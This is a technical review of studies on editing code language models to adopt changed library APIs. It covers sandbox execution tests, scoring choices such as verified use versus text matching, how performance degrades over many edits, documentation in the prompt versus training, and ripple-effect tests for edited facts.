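Chhetri and colleagues test edits by running the code an edited model writes, which gives clearer evidence than a completed sentence of whether the model can use a new name it has produced. They published a first version in November 2025 and later a revision with more problems, more kinds of change and different scoring. Both versions edit the same three code models, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's best coding systems. The figures in the two versions are not comparable, mainly because the first counts adoptions on the same problems used for editing and the revision counts them only on new problems.

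### Invented changes in an altered Python

Chhetri and colleagues invented their changes, such as renaming math.sqrt to math.square_root, so that no model could have been trained on them. Other researchers edit in false facts for the same reason. Real updates would also have made the three models hard to compare, since the models were trained on different data with different cutoff dates.

The invented renames apply to functions like sqrt, tuple and max, which appear constantly in the code that models train on, so an edit has to override a name the model has seen many times. A real update often concerns a rarer function, or a new one with no old name to displace, and editing might work better there. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, though. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *NovelAPIBench* that GRACE, MEMIT and a variant of AlphaEdit did poorly when used to teach Qwen2.5-Coder-7B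 real new functions.

The researchers run each generated program in a sandbox, an isolated copy of Python in which they have installed the new function, removed the old one, and changed nothing else. The problems and their tests come from MBPP and HumanEval, two standard collections of short Python exercises. The revision adds a third collection, APPS.

The sandbox first checks whether a program "compiles", then runs it against the tests. In Python, compiling usually checks only the grammar of the code, and a call to a missing function causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Here, the compilation check also tests whether the calls match the functions that exist in the altered environment. A grammatical program that still calls math.sqrt can therefore count as a compilation failure, so some results look like broken code when the model has only kept writing code as before.

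The study classifies outcomes by these stages. Some programs never compile, and some show no trace of the edit. Others compile but pass only some of their tests, or pass in one sample and fail in the next. Programs that pass every test are either correct adoptions or workarounds. Faulty adoptions compile but fail their tests.

### Adoption after a single edit in the first version

The first version has 797 problems and 65 invented APIs. The researchers used 259 problems to make the edits, held out 328 others that call for an edited function, and used the remaining 210, which involve no edited function, to check for side effects. They tested five editors: constrained fine-tuning, GRACE, MEMIT, PMET and ROME. They ran GRACE at three budgets, labelled 30, 90 and 270, for seven configurations in total. Each model wrote five programs per problem, and the figures below give the share of problems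 on which at least one program had the given outcome.

| Model | Correct adoption (%) | Faulty adoption (%) | Workaround (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 6.5 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 12.9 |

The results behind these averages were uneven across the seven configurations. With CodeLlama, the average of 6.5 percent comes entirely from GRACE, which produced correct adoptions on 2.3, 21.5 and 21.7 percent of problems at its three budgets. Fine-tuning, MEMIT, PMET and ROME produced none.

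The percentages in the workaround column are too high because they cover all three groups of problems. A model should solve unrelated problems without the new function, but these passes count as workarounds. Fine-tuned CodeQwen, for example, had no correct adoptions and a workaround rate of 38.8 percent. It passed only 26.5 percent of the problems used for editing and 28.2 percent of the new ones, but its 61.7 percent pass rate on unrelated problems raised the average. Chhetri and colleagues state that workarounds make up roughly 88 percent of fully correct programs in the first version. That share must be too high for the same reason. Including unrelated problems also lowers the adoption rates, but editors that scored zero would still score zero without them.

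### Where GRACE's correct programs came from

A correct adoption on a problem used for editing is weak evidence that the model took in the edit's meaning, because the edit target was a whole solution to that problem and the model can pass by reproducing it. The study doesn't list adoptions separately for each group of problems, but CodeLlama's pass rates leave little doubt that most were on the problems used for editing.

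| Version of CodeLlama-7B | Problems used for editing (% passed) | New problems (% passed) | Unrelated problems (% passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.5 | 48.5 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.0 | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| GRACE, budget 30 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 39.4 |
| GRACE, budget 90 | 64.5 | 19.2 | 38.7 |
| GRACE, budget 270 | 65.2 | 17.6 | 39.1 |

Raising GRACE's budget from 30 to 90 increased its rate of correct adoption by 19 percentage points. Its pass rate rose by 48 points on the problems used for editing but did not rise on new problems, where GRACE did about as well as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had no correct adoptions anywhere.

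At the two larger budgets, GRACE beat the unedited model by at least 24 points on the problems used for editing. It solved exercises that CodeLlama couldn't solve before. Learning a function's new name wouldn't explain that, but replaying a stored solution would. With a budget of 90, the pass rate rose only from 62.5 percent with one attempt to 64.5 percent with five, while the unedited model gained almost 7 points. This also fits replaying, since a model that repeats a stored solution varies less between attempts than one that works out a solution each time. Rizwan and colleagues found much the same with facts, where GRACE answered every edited prompt and almost no rephrasings.

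The other two models didn't even reproduce the edits' wording. CodeQwen passed 27.2 percent of the problems used for editing at each of GRACE's three budgets, but never correctly adopted an edit. DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate fell from 49.0 percent before editing to 3.8 percent at the largest budget.

### What a workaround shows

Raising a number to the power 0.5 gives its square root in any release of Python, and a careful programmer who was unsure of a new interface might do the same, so calling this workaround a failure seems harsh. Whether a workaround fails depends on why the function changed. If a release adds a required log argument to a function so that every call leaves a record, a program that avoids the function produces the right output but leaves no record. The tests can also be too easy. The revision includes workarounds that run more slowly than the library function and pass only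 because the test inputs are small.

A second objection is that workarounds may mean the edit had no effect. After a single edit, CodeQwen hardly ever wrote the new word. A model that had substituted the word should write it, so this result doesn't fit Chhetri and colleagues' claim that current methods "prioritize surface substitution over semantic understanding". If the edit had no effect on a prompt, the model would either call the old function and fail or solve the problem without it and pass. That mixture of failures and workarounds would not show that the model had misunderstood anything.

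CodeQwen's results look very much like this. With all five editors, between 46.1 and 47.5 percent of new problems had at least one program that compiled. Methods this different are unlikely to do the same amount of damage, and on unrelated problems the share ranged from 81 to 99 percent. The simplest explanation is that on about half of the new problems CodeQwen kept calling a function that the sandbox had removed, whichever editor was used. The study's error counts are consistent with this explanation. CodeQwen accounts for 54.3 percent of the cases in which an edit neither changed the old calls nor brought in the new function, but for only 15.3 percent of the cases that the study classes as genuine compilation errors.

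Running an unedited model in the altered sandbox would settle this, but neither version clearly reports such a run. In the first version, unedited CodeQwen produced compiling code on 99.1 percent of the new problems. A model that had never seen the new names could hardly do that in an environment without the old ones, so the figure presumably comes from ordinary Python. If so, the fall in CodeQwen's pass rate on new problems, from 73.5 percent before editing to 28.2 percent after fine-tuning, mostly reflects the function's removal, and the edit may have contributed very little.

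### Five kinds of change in the revision

The revision has 2,040 problem-API pairs, with 140 edited APIs. It uses 469 pairs for editing and tests the models on 647 new pairs and 924 unrelated ones. It also adds two editors, MALMEN and A-GRACE. A-GRACE adds a small trained network to GRACE that is meant to match inputs by meaning, much as PENME's does.

The larger difference is that the edits in the revision make five kinds of change, while those in the first version replaced each function with an equivalent one. The last column of the table shows what will probably happen to a program that still makes the old call.

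| Change | Old form | New form | An old call in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | `tuple(iterable)` | `create_tuple(iterable)` | Fails the first check, since the name is gone |
| New optional argument | `all(iterable)` | `all(iterable, strict=False)` | Works as before |
| New required argument | `heappush(heap, item)` | `heappush(heap, item, log)` | Fails the first check, since an argument is missing |
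| Reordered arguments | `isinstance(x, int)` | `isinstance(int, x)` | Probably passes the check and fails when it runs |
| New return value | `max(nums)` returns a number | `max(nums)` returns the value and its index | Passes the check, then hands the program a pair |

A rename tests meaning the least, because a model can adopt it correctly just by swapping one word for another. In the first version, even correct use of the new name on a new problem could have come from word substitution alone. Most editors didn't achieve even that, so their failures are more informative than successes would have been.

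Adapting to a new return value takes more than replacing a name. Take a program that computes the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list as `max(nums) - min(nums)`. If max now returns both the largest value and its index, but min is unchanged, Python stops with an error because it can't subtract a number from a pair. An adapted program would contain `max(nums)[0] - min(nums)`, where `[0]` picks out the value. The name max stays the same, so no rule about words would lead a model to add the `[0]`. The model has to represent what the function returns and use that in the next operation.

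Lexical substitution predicts decent scores on renames and poor ones on changes to return values. Separate results for each of the five kinds of change would test this directly, but Chhetri and colleagues report only combined results.

### Separating adoption from avoidance

In the revision, all three models score 1.00 before editing, which suggests that each was tested only on problems it had already solved. After a single edit, between 23 and 69 percent of the new problems still have at least one passing program, depending on the editor and model. Fine-tuning, GRACE and A-GRACE do best, with 62 to 69 percent.

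Those rates overstate how well the editors work, since some of the problems never needed the edited function. Chhetri and colleagues therefore also score a filtered set, which keeps a problem only if the unedited model's program used the function. Fine-tuned CodeLlama's pass rate is 0.63 on all new problems but 0.40 on the filtered ones. Of that 0.40, 0.17 is adoption and 0.23 is workarounds. A problem counts as a workaround only if none of its passing programs uses the edited API correctly.

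| Editor | Model | Compiles | Passes | Adoption | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama-7B | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| GRACE | CodeLlama-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| GRACE | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| GRACE | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
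| A-GRACE | CodeLlama-7B | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| A-GRACE | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| A-GRACE | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Adoption on new problems was 13 to 19 percent, compared with none for CodeQwen in the first version. Not all of this can be taken as learning, because one of the five changes leaves the old call valid. When `all` gains only an optional argument, a program that calls `all(nums)` as before still runs correctly. If the scoring counts that call as a use of the edited API, an edit with no effect would still produce some adoptions.

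The results for GRACE are a reason to suspect this. When a prompt matches none of GRACE's stored entries, the edited model behaves exactly like the original, and in the first version those entries seemed to have almost no effect on new problems. Yet in the revision, GRACE and A-GRACE both have about the same adoption rates as fine-tuning, despite A-GRACE's extra network. Either GRACE's entries now apply to unseen problems far more often, or the rates for all three editors include a baseline of adoptions that no edit caused.

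The scoring rule in an earlier benchmark, *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), would tell these apart. The benchmark also tests invented changes, and it runs each solution twice, once with the new function installed and once with the old. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the new function and fails at least one with the old. This excludes workarounds, which pass both times, and old calls that still work because the new argument is optional. As the paper puts it, "Detecting a call to f is insufficient". The revision lists *CodeUpdateArena* among work that relies on task success alone, but on this point the benchmark's scoring is stricter than the revision's.

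Chhetri and colleagues also assembled a set of problems that cannot be solved with workarounds. The set has five edits and ten test problems, and no edited model scored above 0.20, which is two problems. Two of the ten involve only a new optional argument, so a model unchanged by the edit might pass both. The result is therefore consistent with no adoption at all, but ten problems are too few to show that adoption is rare in general.

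### Splitting a drop into two parts

The revision also separates failures to compile from failures of programs that do compile. For CodeQwen edited with GRACE, on the full set of new problems, the share of problems with a compiling program falls from 1.00 to 0.77, and the overall pass rate falls from 1.00 to 0.69. Among problems with a compiling program, the pass rate therefore falls from 1.00 to about 0.90 (0.69/0.77).

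How much of the total loss of 0.31 belongs to each factor depends on which one changes first. If C falls first, it costs 0.23, and the fall in Q then costs the remaining 0.08. If Q falls first, it costs 0.10, and C then costs 0.21. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, takes the average over both orders. With the subscript 0 for the unedited model and 1 for the edited one, the two shares are

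φ_C = (C₁ − C₀)(Q₀ + Q₁)/2

φ_Q = (Q₁ − Q₀)(C₀ + C₁)/2

Here φ_C is −0.23 × 0.948, or about −0.22, and φ_Q is −0.104 × 0.885, or about −0.09. They add up to the full loss of 0.31, of which compilation accounts for about 70 percent.

With the same editor, CodeQwen had a compilation score of 1.00 on unrelated problems, so editing had not broken its grammar. The loss of 0.22 more likely comes from calls to functions that no longer exist in their old form, which the sandbox rejects at the first check. If so, the loss measures how often the edit failed to take effect.

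MEMIT on DeepSeek-Coder is different because the edit damaged the model's general ability to write code. Its compilation score was 0.45 on new problems and 0.51 on unrelated ones. The first version also suggests this kind of damage, since MEMIT, PMET and ROME accounted for 68 percent of genuine compilation errors. Averaged over the three models, compilation accounts for similar shares of the loss on new problems, 55 percent for MEMIT and 60 percent for GRACE, even though the two methods fail in quite different ways. The difference shows only on unrelated problems, where the shares are 40 percent for MEMIT and 9 percent for GRACE.

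The mix of changes also affects the split, because the same failure to adapt can lower either C or Q. Calling a renamed function by its old name lowers C, but a call that assumes a function's old return value passes the first check and lowers Q.

The edits may not have caused all of the drop on unrelated problems. GRACE hadn't changed the three models' weights, but their pass rates on these problems were still 0.92, 0.93 and 0.83. The models' programs are random samples, so if each model was tested only on problems it had solved once, it would probably fail a few on a second try even without an edit.

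### Many edits in one model

Libraries rarely change one function at a time, so Chhetri and colleagues also applied their edits one after another to the same model, up to 287 in the first version. With MEMIT, PMET and ROME, all three models ended at zero on every measure for all three groups of problems, and none of the programs they produced compiled. More than half of the loss came within the first 10 to 20 edits. GRACE did best on unrelated problems, where CodeQwen still passed 61 percent, but its pass rate on new problems fell from 27.8 percent after single edits to 17.7 percent.

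The revision found the same with its larger set of changes. Most combinations of editor and model fell to nearly zero on both new and unrelated problems, and most failures now occurred during compilation. The decline also occurs outside code. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every editor it applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually lost performance as edits accumulated.

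MEMIT and its relatives may also be unsuited to this task. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls them "fundamentally inapplicable" to code, because they store a fact as a single vector that maps an old answer to a new one. That design suits a one-word answer better than a program of many lines. Their collapse on this test is therefore poor evidence of how they affect a model's grasp of ordinary facts.

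In the first version, the new name never appeared after fine-tuning with a single edit, but it appeared often after many edits, nearly always in programs that didn't work.

| Fine-tuned model | Edits | Correct adoption (%) | Faulty adoption (%) | Workaround (%) | Unrelated problems passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Single | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 38.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Successive | 6.1 | 34.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
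| CodeQwen1.5-7B | Single | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 61.7 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | Successive | 0.3 | 36.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Single | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Successive | 0.5 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |

Constrained fine-tuning changed one matrix in one layer and allowed each weight to move by at most 0.0001, which was apparently too little to bring out a new name in a single edit. Over successive edits, those small changes added up. The names also recurred, since there were 259 editing problems for 65 APIs, or about four per function.

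Fine-tuned CodeQwen, with 36.5 percent faulty adoption and 0.3 percent correct, is the study's starkest case of a model using the new name without its function. Chhetri and colleagues interpret such figures as models inserting the right token without its intended behaviour. But CodeQwen may have failed because it had lost most of its general coding ability. The last column of the table shows that it passed only 4.3 percent of unrelated problems after fine-tuning, compared with 61.9 percent before any editing. A model that can barely write a working program will also fail when it uses a new function, whether or not it has learned what the function does.

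DeepSeek-Coder edited with GRACE is a less dramatic but more informative case. After single edits at the largest budget, it showed faulty adoption on 29.2 percent of problems and correct adoption on 0.9 percent. General damage can't explain this, because the model still passed 33.9 percent of unrelated problems, slightly more than the 30.0 percent it passed before editing. The edit led the model to use the new name, but the programs failed. Lexical substitution would produce this result, but so would a clumsy edit, since GRACE overwrites a hidden state while the model is writing and might derail the rest of the program even if the new call is right. Reading the failed programs to see whether the error lay in the call or elsewhere would help distinguish the two explanations.

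Unedited models also misuse new functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gave 11 unedited models a description of a real API update in the prompt, without the full documentation. On average, they adopted the new API in 74.64 percent of cases, but only 42.55 percent of the code could run. Some of the faulty adoption in edited models may therefore come from ordinary difficulty with unfamiliar functions. An experiment could measure how much by giving the same model the same change once as an edit and once in the prompt.

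## Real library changes and the use of documentation

Real updates often change more than a name. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has deprecated torch.svd in favour of torch.linalg.svd, so the old function still works but will disappear in a later release. Both functions split a matrix into three factors, but torch.svd returns the third factor as V, while torch.linalg.svd returns it already transposed. Suppose a program calls `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)` and later uses `V.T`, the transpose of V, to rebuild A. If a model changes only the function's name, the program will transpose that factor a second time and, for a square matrix, usually compute a wrong answer without raising an error. To adapt fully, the model must also correct the lines that use the result.

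Real updates also make the evidence harder to interpret. The model may have seen the new function in training, so an edit may only have to make it use one familiar name instead of another. And because a deprecated function still runs, a program that uses it can pass every test. Chhetri and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing their changes and removing the old functions.

### Four ways to score one changed function

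Liu and colleagues built the 2024 benchmark *CodeUpdateArena* by having GPT-4 invent 161 updates to 54 Python functions and write 670 problems that require the updates. One of the updated functions is numpy.argsort, which returns the positions of a list's items in ascending order of value. For the scores 20, 50 and 30, it returns 0, 2, 1. The update adds an argument, reverse, that lists the positions in descending order of value instead.

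Suppose the reference answer is `numpy.argsort(scores, reverse=True)`. The table shows four possible answers, each scored in four ways. The last column uses the benchmark's own rule, which requires a program to pass with the new function and fail with the old one.

| Answer | Contains the name | Matches the whole line | Passes the tests | Verified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `numpy.argsort(scores, reverse=True)` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
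| `numpy.argsort(scores, axis=0, reverse=True)` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| `numpy.argsort(scores)[::-1]` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `numpy.argsort(scores, reversed=True)` | Yes | No | No | No |

Matching the whole line rejects the second answer, although `axis=0` makes no difference for a simple list. Running the tests accepts the third answer, which sorts the old way and then flips the result. Verified use classifies all four answers correctly, but it would wrongly accept `numpy.argsort(scores, reverse=False)[::-1]` because the old function rejects the unknown argument, even though the program does the reversing itself.

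The choice of score can greatly change the result. Without any information about the updates, GPT-4 passed the tests on 54.1 percent of first attempts, but only 2.7 percent met the standard for verified use. A researcher who only ran the tests could have concluded that GPT-4 knew half of the updates.

### Correcting deprecated calls

Much of the work on editing code models scores only the text of the output. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared six editors on CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and StableCode-3B. In its benchmark, CLMEEval, a model writes code from a description or summarizes code, and the output is compared with a reference text. CodeLlama edited with GRACE reproduced the reference code for 93.67 percent of the edited descriptions but only 0.03 percent of the rephrased ones. In response, the group introduced A-GRACE, which raised the score on rephrasings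 to an average of 76.63 percent. But a rephrased description has the same reference code as the original, so an editor can succeed by recognizing the request and returning the stored answer.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, added a harder test that uses real deprecations. They began with 145 pairs of deprecated and current functions from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, an evaluation of deprecated calls in seven unedited models. They then found GitHub code that uses the current functions, cut the code off just before the call and asked a model for the next line. They kept a case only if the model wrote the deprecated call in all three attempts, which left 82 pairs and 3,378 edits across three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CodeGemma-2B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

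The researchers compared ten editors. After each edit, they tested the model on the original prompt, a reworded version, a different piece of real code that needs the same function, and five unrelated prompts. ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit produced the new name on fewer than 10 percent of the edited prompts in every model. In Qwen, GRACE produced it on 97.8 percent of the edited prompts but 6.3 percent of the reworded ones, barely above the unedited model's 5.1 percent. A-GRACE reached 88.3 percent on reworded prompts and 47.6 percent on different code.

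The best editor for producing new names was AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to its attention modules. AdaLoRA gives more trainable parameters to the modules that matter most. It also changed about half of the completions on unrelated prompts, so Lin and colleagues developed a version, AdaLoRA-L, that edits fewer layers. For each function, they score the importance of layer i as

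Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

Here L is the model's loss on the tokens of the new function's name, and the sum runs over the layer's n editable weights wᵢⱼ. A high score means small changes to the layer strongly affect whether the model writes that name. AdaLoRA-L freezes layers that score high for every function and edits those that score high only for the target function.

The researchers also compared AdaLoRA-L with ReplaceAPI, which doesn't edit the model. ReplaceAPI searches the model's output for a deprecated name, replaces it with the current one, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue from there.

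| Model | Method | New name, edited prompt (%) | Whole line, edited prompt (%) | New name, different code (%) | Whole line, different code (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 60.4 | 71.4 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | ReplaceAPI | 97.8 | 22.8 | 97.2 | 22.8 | 99.2 |
| CodeGemma-2B | AdaLoRA | 99.0 | 91.7 | 74.2 | 13.6 | 51.2 |
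| CodeGemma-2B | AdaLoRA-L | 99.2 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 17.1 | 85.8 |
| CodeGemma-2B | ReplaceAPI | 98.2 | 21.7 | 96.6 | 22.7 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | AdaLoRA | 98.3 | 89.5 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | AdaLoRA-L | 98.4 | 89.7 | 75.3 | 10.3 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | ReplaceAPI | 98.0 | 13.3 | 97.6 | 14.2 | 86.3 |

Lin and colleagues argue that swapping a name in the output cannot ensure correct arguments, because the model still fills in the rest of the call from outdated knowledge. The reasoning is sound, but the scores don't show that editing with AdaLoRA-L taught a model more about a function's arguments than ReplaceAPI's simple name swap did. On the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L matched the whole line three to seven times as often as ReplaceAPI, but it had trained on those exact lines. On different code, where AdaLoRA-L had no memorized line to repeat, ReplaceAPI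 matched the whole line slightly more often in all three models, though the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

These measures compare the code's text without testing whether the code works, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Matching the whole line probably undercounts correct calls, because a correct call can differ from the reference. It can also miss failures, because the score covers only one line. In the torch.svd example, the error appears later, where the program uses the result.

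The models' training data probably also included many of the new names. Every deprecation in the test predates the training cutoffs of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma. Six of the functions were deprecated after DeepSeek-Coder's cutoff, and edits for those functions carried over slightly less well to different code, but this comparison rests on only 38 cases.

### Training on documentation or on examples

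*CodeUpdateArena* gives clearer evidence about learning, because its updates are invented and its main score requires verified use. Liu and colleagues compared three ways to supply an update, which were putting its documentation in the prompt, training the model on the documentation, and training it on two solved problems that use the update, mixed with examples from another update. The table shows the share of first attempts with verified use. The models are now old, but no later study makes this comparison as directly.

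| Model | No information (%) | Documentation in prompt (%) | Trained on documentation (%) | Trained on examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 34.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 58.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CodeLlama-7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |

Training on documentation had almost no effect, even though the same text helped when it was in the prompt. Training on examples worked much better. Because the test problems were new, the models could not succeed just by repeating a stored program. But the method badly damaged two of the three models. On HumanEval, the first-attempt pass rate fell from 39.8 to 17.0 percent for CodeLlama and from 67.1 to 37.3 percent for DeepSeek-Coder v1.5.

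In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on real changes to the arguments of 220 functions and methods. Training used ten calls to each function or method, and testing used five more. The three test tasks were completing a call, repairing an outdated one, and choosing the right call from four options. The researchers scored the first two tasks with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

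Training with SimPO, which teaches a model to prefer the new call over the old one, raised the completion score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.0 to 26.8. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose only from 29.1 to 36.6 percent, where guessing would give 25. After ordinary fine-tuning, CodeLlama had the best completion score of any model, 31.6, yet its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 10.9 to 9.1 percent. CodeLlama seems to have learned only the wording of the new calls, but a score so far below chance suggests that it also had trouble with the question format.

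### When the prompt contains the update

Testing models with the update in the prompt shows how much of the difficulty is specific to edits. *When LLMs Lag Behind* covers 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and 11 models whose training data ends before then. The models include GPT-4o mini and others ranging from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B to CodeLlama-34B. Each model received a prompt describing an update and had to write a short program that demonstrated it.

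A judge model, GPT-5 mini, decided whether each program had at least partly adopted the update, and the researchers ran only the programs that had. With only a short description in the prompt, 74.64 percent of programs adopted the update and 42.55 percent of those ran, so about 32 percent of all programs did both. Full documentation raised adoption to 92.87 percent and the share of adopting programs that ran to 66.36 percent, so about 62 percent of all programs did both.

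These averages over the 11 models show how the results varied by type of update. The "runs" columns count only programs that adopted the update.

| Update | Adopts, description only (%) | Runs, description only (%) | Adopts, full documentation (%) | Runs, full documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function (45) | 59.2 | 45.7 | 94.8 | 77.2 |
| Changed function (128) | 76.9 | 44.4 | 87.1 | 58.2 |
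| New function (97) | 88.0 | 37.5 | 96.7 | 63.7 |

With full documentation, models had the most trouble with changed functions because, unlike with new functions, they had to override what they had learned about an earlier version. But they rarely reverted entirely to the old function when the prompt contradicted it. The most helpful prompt gave full documentation and told the model to reason step by step and check its work. Of the 2,970 programs written with that prompt, 195 failed to adopt the update. About 82 of those ignored it, 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new.

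Far more programs, 781, adopted the update and then failed to run. Wrong arguments caused about 27 percent of these failures, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour caused another 16 percent. Nearly half were unrelated to the update. So even models that are given the documentation sometimes write a new name without using it correctly, and this problem is not limited to edits. The true rate of misuse may be higher, because a program can run and still compute the wrong result.

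Performance also depends on what the prompt contains. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B different kinds of information about functions it had failed to use unaided. A program passed only if it ran correctly and called the function as the reference solution did. The model passed 3.2 percent of tasks when given a prose explanation of what the function does, 43.0 percent when given the function's name and arguments, and 67.2 percent when given usage examples. With all the information together, including the source code, it passed 71.4 percent. For functions whose arguments had changed, adding the list of arguments to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2 to 71.4 percent, but for new functions it made almost no difference.

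Those scores come from tests that supplied the right documentation. When a search tool had to pick it out from entries for many functions, success with the full information fell from 71.4 to 51.0 percent. Even when the search found the right function, the model did about 6 points worse than when it received that function's documentation directly.

Documentation and training can also work together. On 348 tasks with functions absent from the training data, fine-tuning on other functions raised success with full documentation from 71.3 to 82.8 percent. The share of programs that reimplemented the new function instead of using it fell from 6.9 to 0.3 percent. Without documentation, the fine-tuned model solved only 2.3 percent of the tasks. GRACE, MEMIT and the AlphaEdit variant solved at most 1.7 percent without documentation, but they were also tested on functions that the researchers had not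 edited into the models. This result shows that the edits did not build a general skill with new functions, but it does not measure how well each edit taught its own function.

### Stronger models and older releases

The strongest models in these experiments are well behind current ones. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested newer, unedited models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on functions that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the largest Qwen3.5 model 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was smaller in the better models, but all three scored lower on changed functions. The scores come from matching function names and arguments, so they don't measure how many of the programs would work.

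When models had to fill in a missing call, giving them a description of the function without its name raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number did not raise it further. An edited model should still write the old call when a program must run on an older release, but even strong unedited models made little use of the version number. If an edited model writes the new call for every release, part of that failure may therefore come from the original model.

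Cipollone and colleagues also point out a limit to relying on documentation. A coding agent looks up a function only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and it detects none when the model has learned an outdated version. The wrong functions that models chose in their test were often real ones from the same library, so the code may run without an error that would prompt a search.

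## Whether related facts change with the edited one

Running a program tests whether a model can use a new function name. For facts about people and places, the closest test is to ask about other facts that depend on the edited one. If the model has taken in the new fact, its answers about whatever follows from that fact should change, and its other answers should stay the same.

### One edit and its consequences

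*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the test with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how a model should answer after the edit.

| Test | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
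| Reversed question | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Two steps, through the new sibling | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Two steps, through Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Other siblings | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
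| Unaffected fact | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The alias question is the easiest because its answer is the name the editor trained the model to produce. The question about professions is harder because its answer appears nowhere in the edit, so the model has to combine the edit with what it already knows about Carminowe. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't include the name Prince, which ROME ties the edit to, so the model has to work out the subject, and it may do so only after the edited layer has run.

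Cohen and colleagues turned these tests into RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 questions each. Half of the edits are recent real facts, and the rest are false facts about random or popular subjects. They scored only edits that had worked and only questions that drew on facts the model knew before the edit, so a wrong answer about professions can't be due to the model never having heard of Carminowe.

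The editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND were tested on GPT-2 XL, and some of them also on larger models, up to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. Average scores ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Accuracy on alias questions was at least 86.8 percent in every setting, but scores on the other tests were much lower and varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), accuracy on logical consequences such as reversed questions was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

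### Can the model draw the inference at all?

An edited model might fail these questions because it can't make such inferences about any fact, edited or not. To check, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Edited subjects | Test | ROME (%) | Fact in prompt (%) |
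|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Logical consequences | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random | Unaffected facts about the subject | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular | Logical consequences | 22.0 | 57.2 |
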